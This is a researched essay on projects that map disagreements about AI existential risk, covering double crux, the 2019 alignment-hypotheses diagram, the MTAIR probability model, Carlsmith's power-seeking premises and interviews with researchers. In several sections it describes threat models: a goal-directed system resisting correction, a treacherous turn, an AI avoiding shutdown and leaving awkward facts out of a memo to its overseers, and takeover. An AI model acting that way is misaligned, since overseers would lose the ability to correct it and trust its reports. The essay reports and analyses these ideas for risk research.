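# Mapping the disagreements about AI risk: crux maps, interviews and structured debates

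## What a crux is, and the 2019 diagram of alignment hypotheses

Researchers disagree about how likely advanced artificial intelligence is to cause an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Some put the chance near zero and others think it more likely than not, though many people on both sides have read the same arguments. Nielsen (2025) argues in the talk *ASI existential risk* that experts differ so strongly partly because many people find it implausible that a superintelligent system would escape human control, and so dismiss the whole danger. Nielsen thinks the main danger is instead the power that such systems would confer and the dangerous technologies they would bring within reach.

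If one researcher estimates 2 percent and another 40, the figures show how far apart they are but not why. The two may expect different kinds of machine, a different pace of progress, or different behaviour from the companies involved. Since 2019, several projects have tried to find the causes of such disagreements. Some drew diagrams of the disputed claims or built probability models from them, while others interviewed researchers or brought opponents together to talk and to forecast. Nearly all of them rely on the idea of a crux.

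### Cruxes and double cruxes

A crux is a claim that, if you changed your mind about it, would change your mind about a larger question. For example, two parents might disagree about school uniforms. One favours them because she thinks they make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge each other by their clothes. She would stop supporting uniforms if she learned that they have no such effect, so this claim is a crux for her. The other parent opposes uniforms and thinks they don't have this effect, but he would support them if someone showed him that they do. The claim is therefore a crux for him too, which makes it a double crux.

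The term and the uniforms example come from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning. Sabien (2017) explained the technique to the public in *Double crux*, an essay CFAR posted on its own site. "Double crux" refers to both the shared claim and the conversation in which two people look for it.

A double crux session has five steps. First, the partners find a disagreement, which can be a difference in confidence (60 percent against 90) or a flat contradiction. Second, they make it concrete by defining terms and choosing a test case, so that "should you be more outgoing?" becomes "should you have said hello to Steve in the office yesterday?". Third, each partner looks for their own cruxes, and they compare lists to find a claim on which they also disagree. Fourth, they imagine that claim settled each way and check whether their views on the original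 question would change. Fifth, they repeat the process, because the first double crux is often too vague to look up, and another round or two may produce a claim they can settle by research.

In *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, Sabien counts a session as successful when both partners accept the same if-then statements. For example, they might agree that schools should have uniforms if uniforms prevent bullying, and should not if they don't. The partners may still disagree about whether uniforms prevent bullying, but they agree that the decision depends on it.

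CFAR hoped the method would help with heavy subjects and named existential risk as one. The cases that Dan, a CFAR staff member, listed as especially suitable are smaller, mostly practical choices such as whether to revive an old web forum or start a new one. The difference matters, because a strict crux is a demanding thing. If you would give up A on learning that B is false, then by your own lights A cannot hold without B, and your probability for A should not exceed your probability for B:

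P(A) ≤ P(B)

If a parent is 90 percent sure that uniforms are a good idea but only 60 percent sure that they blur class lines, the belief about class lines is one strong reason among several, not a crux. Critics of double crux argue that careful people's beliefs about hard questions mostly rest on several reasons in this way. CFAR allows for this, and advises someone who has eight supporting claims, any five of which would be enough, to say so and carry on.

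There is little evidence that the technique works. Sabien's chapter reports "some preliminary success" with a method that "has yet to receive formal study". CFAR instructors informally compared two groups at one workshop, where half the participants learned double crux and the other half heard how truth-seeking conversations go wrong. The double crux group was then noticeably better at resolving disagreements. But only that group had also learned to turn a disagreement into concrete predictions, which alone might explain the difference.

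*Testing the Efficacy of Disagreement Resolution Techniques* proposes a randomized trial of double crux but reports no results. Strangers assign probabilities to the answers of multiple-choice questions. The experimenter pairs people whose answers differ widely and randomly assigns each pair to one of three groups. One group simply talks, one first gets general advice on useful conversation, and one first takes a short course in double crux. After at least half an hour of discussion, everyone gives new probabilities and earns money for accuracy. The experimenter then measures how far each person moved towards the truth, in bits, and how much closer the partners came to each other, right or wrong. For the first measure, someone who goes from 20 percent on the right answer (odds of 1 to 4) to 50 percent (odds of 1 to 1) has multiplied the odds by four, a gain of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Measuring both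 is a good design because two people can converge on a false answer.

It is also unclear whether people can name their own cruxes. Sabien assumes that each partner knows the structure of their own beliefs much better than the other partner does. Language models, at least, did badly on a test of the corresponding ability. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, had models repeatedly forecast 59 basketball games and 15 other events, and collected the factual questions on which the repeated forecasts split. They also asked a model to predict those questions in advance. The two lists overlapped less than they did after the same items were randomly shuffled. Part of the mismatch may be due to different levels of detail. Before one game, the model named free-throw shooting as a possible deciding factor, while the forecasts split over specifics such as whether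 a team had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier match. People may know their own cruxes better than the models did, but anyone's first list still deserves some suspicion.

### The diagram

A crux map covers many claims and is meant for many possible readers, whereas a double crux is a single claim between two people. Each box, or node, in the map stands for a claim or a quantity, and each arrow, or edge, shows that one bears on another and eventually on the conclusion. *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (Cottier and Shah, 2019), published that August, presents such a map. "Alignment" there means making sure that an AI system dependably does, or at least attempts, what the person overseeing it wants. Rohin Shah was then a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

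Many people had already written arguments for AI risk, but Cottier and Shah thought the field lacked an account of why someone would favour one of those arguments over another. They wanted to help researchers identify their disagreements and discuss them more productively. They later said they included an idea only if it connected closely with the problem of AI systems optimising against humans and someone had explained it well enough for them to find it plausible. They left out important premises that few people in the field disputed, such as orthogonality, the thesis that a system of any intelligence could have almost any goal.

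*Resources for AI Alignment Cartography* (Gyrodiot, 2020), a pseudonymous researcher's survey of such maps, sorts the diagram's contents into hypotheses, scenarios, research agendas and catastrophic problems. The text accompanying the diagram discusses fifteen hypotheses, each phrased as a question. Several are about the kind of system people will build. Others are about pace, such as whether AI capabilities will jump on the way to human level or just after it, which would leave less time to correct mistakes. The rest are about what alignment requires and whether a failure would come as a surprise or develop gradually.

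Some arrows are labelled "yes", "no" or "defer", with a line of reasoning beside them. Cottier and Shah warned that arrows represent flows of evidence or soft relations, not logical implication. A reader who accepts the box at the tail of an arrow has some reason to favour the box at its head, but can still reject the reasoning in between.

Cottier and Shah called the hypothesis "Agentive AGI?" a strong crux. The question is whether the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) will be best modelled as a unitary, unbounded, goal-directed agent. AGI here means a system that at least matches any human's ability at almost all economically relevant cognitive tasks. "Goal-directed" had no formal definition, but Cottier and Shah used it for behaviour that carries over to new circumstances and tends to acquire power and resources.

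A reader who answers yes has reason to worry about the scenario "Incorrigible goal-directed superintelligence", in which a system far more capable than people pursues its goal and resists their corrections. The answer also bears on "Inconspicuous failure?", the hypothesis that a catastrophic failure would be overwhelmingly hard to anticipate. The reasoning is that if a safeguard blocks one route to its goal, a goal-directed system will take the nearest route still open. Such a system may also have an incentive to behave well until it is strong enough not to need to, which the literature calls a treacherous turn. If so, trial and error is a poor plan, because people might not recover from the first serious error. The matching research approach is "(Near) proof-level assurance of alignment", which seeks something close to mathematical certainty that the system is safe. Cottier and Shah associated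 the worry about inconspicuous failure most with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group long pessimistic about alignment.

A reader who answers no may favor Eric Drexler's alternative, comprehensive AI services. Drexler argued in 2019 that general intelligence could arrive as a large collection of task-oriented systems that engineers build step by step, with no single self-improving agent among them. In that case, people could more plausibly "Use feedback loops to correct course as we go" by deploying systems, watching for failures, repairing them and continuing.

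Even in a world full of AI services, someone might still build an agent. The next box, "Incentive for agentive AGI?", concerns whether unitary agents offer a worthwhile advantage. They might be much more efficient, people find agents easier to think about, and some people simply want to build something humanlike. The argument against is that agents may be too risky or too difficult, so developers would do better to settle for services.

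Efficiency depends partly on another box, "Modularity over integration?". Modular systems benefit from specialisation but need extra effort to coordinate and share information. Specialisation among human workers seems to favour modularity, though limited brain size might be the only reason they specialise. The success of systems that learn a task from end to end suggests an advantage for integration.

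An agent could also arise unintentionally. Natural selection optimised for reproduction and produced humans, who pursue pleasure even when it does not aid reproduction. "Mesa-optimisation?" is the hypothesis that AI training could likewise produce a powerful optimiser with its own aims. Disaster is also possible in a slow, service-based future. Under "Creeping failure?", each small extension of AI's influence makes economic sense, but problems accumulate and society comes to depend on a system it can no longer steer.

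"Defer" is for people who think the notion of agency is too confused to support either answer. Cottier and Shah had some sympathy with this view, and wrote that the debate needed clearer notions of agency and goal-directedness to advance.

### What readers found missing

One commenter pointed out that the diagram covers only accidents. It omits misuse, in which people use AI for harmful ends, and structural risk, in which AI makes some other danger worse, such as nuclear war. Cottier agreed that these deserved maps too. He said he and Shah had limited the scope partly out of personal interest, and he suspected that the literature on misuse and structural risk was still too small to map, though he said he might be misjudging it.

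The same reader pointed out that the diagram also leaves out how careful AI developers will be, a more damaging omission because the question falls within the diagram's scope. Shah expected researchers to fix safety problems properly, because extinction would be as bad for developers as for everyone else. The reader had the impression that many people at MIRI expected superficial patches, and added that an institution bears only part of the harm from extinction and so may take too little care. Even if correcting course is technically possible, institutions determine whether anyone does it. Two people could therefore give identical answers to every box and still differ greatly about the danger. Cottier accepted the question of developers' care as "a real crux".

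The diagram also has no box for timelines, meaning beliefs about when AGI will arrive. But someone who expects AGI soon may think that proof-level assurance would take too long and turn to safety work on existing methods. Cottier replied that he and Shah had not tried to account for timelines fully, and that others were preparing work on them.

Other complaints were about the arrows. When asked why one ran from agentive AGI to humans being "economically outcompeted", Cottier said he could only reconstruct the reason, because some months had passed and he had not written it down in detail. He had left out another possible arrow because the connection seemed too weak for the diagram's "clutter budget". In October 2021 a commenter who had been using the diagram as a rubric for analysing technology companies pointed out that it had no arrow from "ML scales to AGI?" to "Many powerful AIs". It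 also had none from comprehensive AI services to the use of feedback loops, though better tools ought to help people correct course. The commenter had begun to rebuild the diagram in belief-network software to attach numbers to it.

Without probabilities, the diagram cannot show how much a disagreement about one box changes the overall estimate of risk. Suppose two people agree that catastrophe has a probability of 30 percent if the first AGI is an agent and 5 percent if it is not, but one thinks an agent 80 percent likely and the other 20 percent. The first should put the overall risk at 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 25 percent, and the second at 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 10 percent. Their disagreement about whether the first AGI will be an agent therefore accounts for a difference of 15 percentage points. If they thought catastrophe equally likely in both cases, the same disagreement would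 not change their estimates of the overall risk.

### Two of the boxes in late 2026

"ML scales to AGI?" concerns whether the machine learning of 2019 can reach and surpass general human level without fundamental changes in its assumptions or methods. The evidence since then favours yes. The leading general-purpose systems of late 2026 are still neural networks that learn from data and by reinforcement, and they work across a range of subjects that once required separate programs. For example, Reber and colleagues used the same forecasting agent, built on language models, for basketball and for events in geopolitics, economics and science. But breadth alone does not meet Cottier and Shah's bar, which is parity with any human at almost all economically relevant cognitive tasks. People can also still disagree about how much methods must change to count as a new paradigm.

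Whether machine learning scales affects the rest of the diagram less than one might expect. If it does scale, the case for safety research on present-day machine learning is stronger, because a change of paradigm could have made that research irrelevant. Foundational research had two separate justifications in 2019. One was doubt that machine learning would scale, which has since weakened. The other, which has not weakened, was the belief that alignment needs deep insight into intelligence whether or not machine learning scales.

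The evidence on "Incentive for agentive AGI?" is harder to interpret. Developers now build and sell AI agents, systems that take a series of actions towards a goal, so there is clearly demand for agents of some sort. But the 2019 box was about unitary agents as opposed to other very capable systems. The forecasting agent in Reber and colleagues' study gathers evidence from the web, picks the factors that matter, weighs them and writes down a probability. It is an agent in the 2026 sense of the word, but it also carries out a bounded sequence of steps in answer to one request, which fits Drexler's picture of services. Someone who answered yes in 2019 and someone who answered no could both cite it as support. The vagueness that Cottier and Shah complained of now makes their own question hard to score.

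### Who built on it

Gyrodiot wanted a map that newcomers could act on, but found it hard to use the diagram to answer questions such as which events would make a given line of research irrelevant, and planned an interactive successor. Aryeh Englander replied that he was running "a large-scale version" with contributors from several organisations. The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project, which extended the diagram into a probability model, published an introduction in August 2021. Posts linking to *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* appeared until at least June 2024, including a 2020 collection of AGI predictions and a 2022 essay on uncertainty in AI forecasts.

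The diagram's successors and the links to it are evidence that people in the field knew of it and thought the approach worth continuing. Nobody measured whether it changed readers' views, or whether two people who disagreed used it to find the source of their disagreement. Later studies used other methods to test whether finding cruxes narrows disagreement, notably the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, a joint study by 22 people who disagreed about the risk.

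## The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project: from a diagram to a probability model

The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project (MTAIR) set out to add probabilities to the 2019 diagram, along with a way to work out how a disagreement about one box affects the conclusion. Its leaders were Daniel Eth of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, David Manheim, and Aryeh Englander of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. The laboratory funded the first year, when the project was still called "AI Forecasting: What Could Possibly Go Wrong?". Members from outside the laboratory began as volunteers, and the Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruism grant-maker, later supported most of them. Ben Cottier joined the team, and Rohin Shah commented on its work.

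The team planned to draw a larger map of hypotheses, research agendas and catastrophe scenarios, and then add experts' probability estimates. A finished model could estimate the chance of a particular catastrophe, or how much a line of safety research would reduce it. Eight posts presented the map in 2021, when the team said the numerical part was still largely in planning. The abstract of the summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), describes software that "can incorporate probability estimates" but gives no estimate of the risk.

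### How the model works

The team built the map in Analytica, a commercial modelling program. The map has single nodes like those in the 2019 diagram, and also modules, which are boxes that contain smaller diagrams. A reader can look at the whole argument or open one part of it.

An arrow still means that one node bears on another, here by changing the second node's probability, but the first need not cause the second. For example, the history of human evolution may be evidence of how hard intelligence is to produce, but it doesn't cause progress in AI.

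The arrows never form a loop, so the software can calculate the nodes in order, from inputs to conclusions. Without loops, feedback is awkward to represent. If an AI accident leads to regulation, and regulation makes later accidents less likely, the modeller must draw earlier and later accidents as separate nodes or leave the effect out.

The team planned to run the model using Monte Carlo simulation. The software draws a random value for each input, according to the probabilities an expert has given, and calculates everything that depends on those inputs. It repeats this thousands of times. If 700 of 10,000 runs end in catastrophe, the estimated probability of catastrophe is 7 percent. Users could substitute their own probabilities and see how much the result changed.

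### From hardware to points of no return

The map begins with the inputs to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), roughly, machines that can do almost all economically useful information work that people do. Separate modules cover hardware, neuroscience, progress in AI methods and the race between developers. Another covers analogies and general expectations about intelligence, which affect estimates of when HLMI might arrive and how quickly it might improve.

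The middle of the map covers the possible paths to HLMI, the speed of progress around and after its arrival ("takeoff"), and mesa-optimisation. These feed into whether HLMI will be misaligned. In the team's account, misalignment requires that HLMI arrives, that nobody has aligned it beforehand, and that people cannot correct it afterwards. Correction is easier if the system does not resist it. If the system resists, people must notice its misbehaviour and stop it in time.

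The speed of takeoff therefore affects the conclusion through more than one path. Fast progress leaves less time for correction and makes it more likely that one project will outgrow its rivals. Two people who disagree about speed may then disagree about both outcomes, even though their only underlying dispute is about speed.

The map ends at points of no return and does not model the catastrophes that follow. In one group of scenarios, a project or coalition whose aims lead to catastrophe gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to neutralise any opposition. Those aims may belong to the people in charge, so the map includes a form of misuse that the 2019 diagram left out. In the other group, nobody gains such an advantage, but humanity still loses control. AI systems might pursue poor proxies for what people want, or many of them might fail together after society comes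 to depend on them. Competition might also destroy most of what people value, even if each system does what its owner intends.

The team tried to estimate how large a lead would give a project a decisive advantage. As an upper bound, they used the point at which the project accounts for more than half of world output. A project that starts at 1 percent must grow 99-fold relative to the rest of the economy to reach half, which takes about 6.6 doublings. A two-year lead is too short if the project's relative size doubles every six months, since growth to half then takes 3.3 years, but it is enough if the doubling time is three months, which shortens the growth to about 1.7 years. The team thought the real threshold could be much lower, because people have taken over states through political manipulation without first owning much of the economy.

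The team acknowledged that this part of the map was too binary. It could not represent recovery from a temporary loss of control, or a world with both aligned and misaligned systems.

### Concepts before numbers

The usual next step would be to ask experts for a probability at every node and combine the answers. The team held back because experts might interpret the same question differently. For example, researchers who define "mesa-optimiser" differently would give probabilities for different claims when asked whether mesa-optimisers will emerge. People who have never worried about the problem may be unable to answer, which would bias the sample.

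Manheim, Ross Gruetzemacher and Julie Marble therefore worked on a way to study experts' concepts first. They adapted pile sorting, a method from anthropology and sociology. Each participant groups cards bearing AI safety terms however seems useful, explaining why along the way. The participant can add missing terms, or copy a card that belongs in two groups. The interviewer asks what the terms mean, how the groups relate and whether other people would sort them the same way. The researchers then compare the sorted cards and their notes across experts. They had not worked out how to summarise the results except in long qualitative discussions.

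When the team described the method in 2021, they had tried it only on themselves, and they do not appear to have published any results from outside experts since. They also hoped that readers would respond to the posts. In *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, one of the project's leaders, posting as Davidmanheim (2021), called this "a form of expert engagement / elicitation". The Alignment Forum's index of the series shows 26 comments across the eight posts, but none on the post about elicitation, which asked readers how to proceed.

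The team's last substantial publication seems to be a smaller model from 2023. Other researchers have since combined risk models with expert elicitation on narrower subjects. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, for example, describes nine probabilistic models of cyber attacks that use AI. In its method, experts estimate how measurable indicators, such as benchmark scores, affect each step of an attack.

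### Six premises with numbers in them

Sammy Martin, Lonnie Chrisman and Englander built the 2023 model, which ran in a web browser and had about 150 components. They took most of its structure from the report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* rather than filling in the 2021 map. Joseph Carlsmith wrote the report while he was an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The premises concern APS systems, which have advanced capabilities, can plan, and understand their strategic situation. The table shows his original figures beside those of an invented second person.

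| Premise | Carlsmith | Second person |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1. It is feasible to build APS systems by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 80% |
| 3. Systems that avoid unintended power-seeking are much harder to build than attractive ones that don't | 40% | 80% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 65% |
| 5. This permanently disempowers humanity | 40% | 80% |
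| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% |
| **All six** | **about 5%** | **about 21%** |

The second person's total is four times Carlsmith's because their probabilities for premises 3 and 5 are each twice as high. In percentage points, how much of the gap each premise accounts for depends on which you change first. Changing premise 3 first raises the risk from 5.1 to 10.3 percent, and then changing premise 5 raises it to 20.6, so premise 5 seems to matter twice as much. Reversing the order makes premise 3 seem to matter twice as much.

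The comparison lets these two people set aside when APS systems will be feasible and discuss how hard alignment is and whether people could stop a system that had begun to seek power. Shah made a real comparison of this kind in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of alignment research. He filled in the six probabilities without looking at Carlsmith's and got 3 percent, which he later thought should be nearer 4. He said they differed mainly because he was more optimistic about possible remedies, though he considered the gap tiny compared with their shared uncertainty.

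A total alone doesn't give this guidance. According to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of the report, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 percent a year later. Doubling the probability of either premise 3 or premise 5 would have raised it that much.

Even the full list hides disagreements about which premises belong on it. In *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a reader quotes Carlsmith as saying he would probably add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that do not fit all six premises. Nate Soares of MIRI objected more fundamentally that the argument should list what must go right for humanity to survive, and he replaced the six steps with three. He gave 85 percent to APS systems arriving in time, 95 percent to alignment being difficult if they do, and 95 percent to catastrophe if people deploy misaligned systems, for a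 total of at least 77 percent. Comparing rows does not show where he and Carlsmith disagree, because his final step combines several of Carlsmith's. The 2023 model has no total for some reviewers who would not accept the six steps, so its comparison leaves out some of the people who disagreed most deeply.

You cannot use the same arithmetic to split a gap between two groups, because medians and other group summaries need not multiply the way one person's probabilities do. For example, a group of superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, put premises 4, 5 and 6 at 25, 5 and 40 percent. Those three alone multiply to 0.5 percent, yet the group's probability for all six premises was higher, at 1 percent.

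### Conflicting experts and uncertain probabilities

Open Philanthropy had asked several researchers to review Carlsmith's report and give their own probabilities, and the 2023 model used their estimates. Users could see what each reviewer's figures implied, weight the reviewers differently, and add their own estimates. The median total probability was about 9 percent, but the totals varied widely.

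Martin, Chrisman and Englander also used the reviewers' disagreement to represent what they called meta-uncertainty. Instead of a single probability for each premise, the model could use a range of probabilities whose spread matched that of the reviewers' answers. When they applied increasing amounts of meta-uncertainty to Carlsmith's figures, the median risk fell from 5 percent to about 0.75 percent, so greater uncertainty appeared to reduce the risk.

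A smaller case shows why this is an illusion. Suppose catastrophe requires two premises, and for each you are torn equally between 10 and 90 percent. If the two doubts are independent, the product is equally likely to be 1, 9, 9 or 81 percent. The median is 9 percent, but the mean is 25, exactly what you get by giving each premise its average of 50 percent. For a decision based on expected outcomes, the mean is the right figure. The general rule is:

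E[xy] = E[x]E[y] + cov(x, y)

The covariance term, cov(x, y), is zero when the two doubts are independent, as the 2023 model assumed. It is positive if someone who turns out to be too optimistic about alignment is probably also too optimistic about stopping a dangerous system. In the small case, if the premises are always either both at 10 percent or both at 90 percent, the mean rises from 25 to 41 percent. Martin, Chrisman and Englander acknowledged that the real covariances were probably not zero, but did not estimate them.

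They also let users include "outside view" considerations, which judge the argument by its type rather than its steps, such as the poor record of past predictions of catastrophe and the difficulty of long-range forecasting. Such general doubts helped explain why superforecasters remained sceptical after discussions with AI safety researchers. Users chose how much weight to give the outside view. If someone's estimate is 5 percent from the six premises and 1 percent from the outside view, an average with three times as much weight on the premises gives 4 percent, while equal weights give 3 percent.

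A member of the team took the model to a workshop with fellows of PIBBSS, a research programme that studies intelligence across natural and artificial systems. The fellows wanted more weight on the outside view and suggested equal weights. They pointed out that financial markets did not seem to be pricing in near-term transformative AI. They also found "advanced capabilities" too vague and wanted to replace it with measurable skills, such as hacking or producing propaganda.

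Their objections to the premises themselves were more serious. Premise 3 can be true in a world where careful developers have aligned systems and reckless ones don't, and also in a world where every system is misaligned. Aligned systems in the first world might help with defence, so premise 4 should have a different probability in each world, and a single figure has to average over both. Some fellows proposed splitting premise 3 to separate how hard it is to build aligned systems from how likely people are to build misaligned ones. The trillion-dollar threshold was also a poor fit for a takeover in which a system gains power gradually and legally, with little visible damage along the way. Two people could therefore give premise 4 the same number while imagining different events.

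### Extracting models from texts

Building such models by hand is slow. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Bayreuth, describes AMTAIR, an attempt to automate the work with language models. The system first extracts an argument's claims and the causal links between them. It then generates a question for each probability the network needs and looks for answers in the text. The number of questions grows quickly, since a claim with three yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of their eight combinations. Where the text gives no answer, the system assumes maximum uncertainty, which for a yes-or-no claim means 50 percent.

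In the thesis chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, Meyer reports that the first attempts failed because half the nodes were subtly wrong, some arrows pointed backwards, and repeated runs produced different structures. Separating structure from probabilities helped. *AMTAIR*, the chapter on the finished system, describes a network of 23 nodes and 29 arrows that the system extracted from Carlsmith's report in minutes.

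Meyer did not measure how accurate the extractions were. The chapter's target is to get perhaps 70 to 80 percent of the structure right, which it suggests would make the system useful. When two people independently mapped a paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen on the risks of near-term AI, they largely agreed on the structure, but some of their probabilities differed by as much as 30 percentage points. According to an appendix, *Bucknall Case Study*, Meyer chose the paper partly because it discusses its causal pathways explicitly, so agreement on structure may be lower for other texts. The gap in probabilities is a problem for any method of this kind, because there is no correct number to extract when an author writes only that AI "may" intensify cyber warfare.

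Some of the numbers in the thesis are wrong. In a toy example about rain, a sprinkler and wet grass, the stated conditional probabilities imply that the sprinkler is on 32 percent of the time and the grass is wet about 45 percent, but the results table has these two figures almost exactly swapped. The thesis also gives two different sets of probabilities for Carlsmith's premises, and neither matches his original figures. Meyer acknowledges in the *Discussion* chapter that the system can miss connections an author leaves unstated, and recommends that people check the structure before adding numbers.

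Meyer also writes that some disagreements "evaporated" once people working on MTAIR had to state probabilities, but names no example. Nobody seems to have recorded people's estimates before and after they used either MTAIR model, and no published account identifies a decision that resulted from one. Martin, Chrisman and Englander argued that modelling can break a deadlock, using the example of a dispute over old oil platforms off Santa Barbara, where 20 of 22 organisations came to support the same plan after modellers joined the discussion. California then passed a law based on that plan. Those organisations were choosing among a few ways to deal with structures that already existed, so they had much firmer evidence to put into a model than anyone has for Carlsmith's fifth premise.

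## Interviews with researchers about why they do or do not worry

The 2019 diagram and MTAIR's map rest mostly on arguments already written down. McLean (2024) argued in *Big Picture AI Safety* that it is worth asking people directly because many ideas about AI risk exist only in researchers' heads or come up over lunch at AI laboratories.

Interviews can also reach people who have never heard the arguments for worrying about AI. These people will not have published a reply, but they can give one when an interviewer explains the arguments. Such people were common in early 2022. Of the 97 AI researchers Vael Gates interviewed that February and March, 76 percent had heard of AI safety in some form, but only 41 percent had heard of AI alignment.

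### What 97 AI researchers said in 2022

Gates was then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates picked 92 of the researchers at random from submissions to the 2021 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences, and found the other five through recommendations. Most were early in their careers, with a median age of about 30, and 38 were doctoral students. Gates wrote that the invitation did not mention AI safety, which should have kept it from attracting mainly people with strong views on the subject.

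The conversations lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates asked whether AI would ever be able to replace people in all current jobs, then made two arguments using an imaginary AI chief executive. The alignment argument imagines a designer telling the system to maximise profit without exploiting people or causing side effects. Nobody knows how to turn such wishes into a precise mathematical objective, so a highly intelligent system may pursue something its designer did not intend. The incentives argument is that the system will notice that its plans fail when people shut it down or withhold approval. This gives it a reason to avoid shutdown and to leave awkward facts out of a one-page memo for its overseers, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

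| Claim | Accepted it at some point | Rejected it at some point | Did both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI this capable will exist one day | 73 | 30 | 9 |
| The alignment argument is valid | 55 | 58 | at least 18 |
| The incentives argument is valid | 55 | 51 | at least 15 |

The last column affects how to read the others. The published analysis counts anyone who ever accepted the alignment argument as accepting it, which gives 55 people for and 40 against. Counting anyone who ever rejected the argument as rejecting it would give 58 against and at most 37 for. The interviews therefore show that many researchers had no settled view, but not which side had the majority.

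Some people rejected the alignment argument because they expected developers to solve the problem in the normal course of building AI, or to catch failures in testing before release. Others said that nobody would give a powerful system a badly designed objective, or that alignment need not be perfect. Another objection was that humans are misaligned with one another too, which suggests a limit to how bad the problem can get. The most common replies to the incentives argument were that designers would not choose an objective that produced such behaviour, and that humans or other AI systems would be watching. Seventeen people said misuse worried them more than misalignment, and eleven thought other large-scale risks were more dangerous.

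Several of these objections are predictions about how developers will behave, a subject that a reader found missing from the 2019 diagram. Someone who expects developers to test thoroughly can accept everything Gates said about objectives and still not worry.

The counts are rough. One person did most of the tagging, which meant labelling transcript passages with short descriptions of the view expressed. Gates helped and made some corrections but did not check every tag, and the taggers knew whose transcript they were reading. Gates also chose some questions based on how interested the person seemed. For example, only 55 people have a recorded answer about whether they would work on alignment, because Gates tended not to ask those who had rejected the arguments. Thirteen of the 55 were potentially interested, and nearly all of them wanted to learn more first, or needed a specific research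 question or some incentive.

*AI Safety Arguments*, an interactive guide, is based mainly on these interviews. It also draws on Lukas Trötzmüller's interviews with 22 members of the effective altruism movement, chosen because they were sceptical of the usual arguments about AI risk or of the importance of working on it.

### Whether the conversations had lasting effects

In July 2022, five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Forty-two of them (51 percent) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15 percent) said it had led them to take a new action in their work.

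The 51 percent would fall only to 49 if all four people who didn't answer had said no. The figure is still hard to interpret, because the question allowed only a yes or no and didn't cover what had changed or in which direction. Of those who had accepted the alignment argument, 45 percent reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60 percent of everyone else. Some of the doubters may have been persuaded, but others may have found the discussion interesting or become surer of their objections. During the interviews, Gates had also asked some people whether they had changed their mind about anything. Of the 19 who said no and later answered the follow-up, seven reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, so the phrase must include effects much smaller than a change of mind.

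There was no control group either, so the interviewees had to judge for themselves how much of any change came from one conversation and how much from five months of other reading and news. The person asking them had also made the case for concern, and the same email requested permission to publish their transcripts, so some may have reported a change out of politeness.

Even where beliefs did change, the arguments may not have been the cause. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (Gates, 2022) compares the interviews to therapy, in which the relationship between two people affects how open they are, separately from how persuasive the arguments are. Gates thought it probably helped to be friendly, know the field and have visible marks of status.

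All 12 people who reported a new action had either said they would not work on alignment research or have no recorded answer to that question. No one who had said they might be interested in such research reported a new action, and neither did the three people already doing it. The 15 percent is therefore not a count of recruits to alignment research.

The transcripts record what people said before and after, so they give a smaller but clearer sign that some changed their views. Of the 30 people who said at some point that AI able to do every job would never exist, nine also gave a date for it. The analysts checked four of these nine conversations, and in each the person said "never" before giving a date. The shift was often modest, since four of the nine chose a date more than 200 years away, and some may have been responding to a clearer explanation of the question.

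### Disagreements among people who know the arguments

Most of Gates's interviewees were new to the subject. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, had earlier talked to five relatively optimistic people, most of whom knew the debate well: Paul Christiano, Ernest Davis, Adam Gleave, Robin Hanson and Rohin Shah. All five seemed to expect AI to improve without a sudden jump. Shah was optimistic mainly because he thought gradual progress would let developers correct problems as they appeared, and that systems would fail in small ways before they could fail catastrophically. He said he would be quite worried if an AI twice as capable as a human were followed a few months later by one 10,000 times as capable.

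Shah was optimistic only in a relative sense, since he put the chance that AI would be safe without extra intervention at 90 percent, which leaves a 10 percent chance that it would not.

Asya Bergal, who wrote up the interviews, noticed that few of the reasons depended on technical knowledge of safety problems. For instance, Hanson argued that innovation mostly comes in many small steps, and cited the steady improvement of locomotives and the spread of citations across academic papers. Christiano pointed out that problems in algorithms often look hopeless and then get solved after ten years of effort. Bergal thought economists or sociologists might judge some of these claims better than safety researchers. Shah and Christiano both said that evidence about how institutions handle such problems could change their minds, so a history of how companies have dealt with faulty software might do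 more to settle this dispute than another paper on alignment.

The optimists differed in how much they trusted developers. Gleave expected AI researchers to try to solve the problems, but worried that the field preferred flashy results to reliable systems and would not change without strong outside pressure. Several of the five also said they did not understand why MIRI, the most pessimistic group, held its views.

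McLean's interviews have the same gap. He interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. He also approached some of MIRI's staff, but none were available. Many of his interviewees criticised MIRI, and he had little chance to include its replies.

All 17 were at least somewhat persuaded that AI poses an existential risk, but they disagreed about how disaster would happen. Seven gave some credence to the standard story, in which a misaligned system takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Others emphasised misuse, extreme inequality or a gradual loss of human influence. They also disagreed about whether the greater danger came from the large companies' own models or from models that anyone can download.

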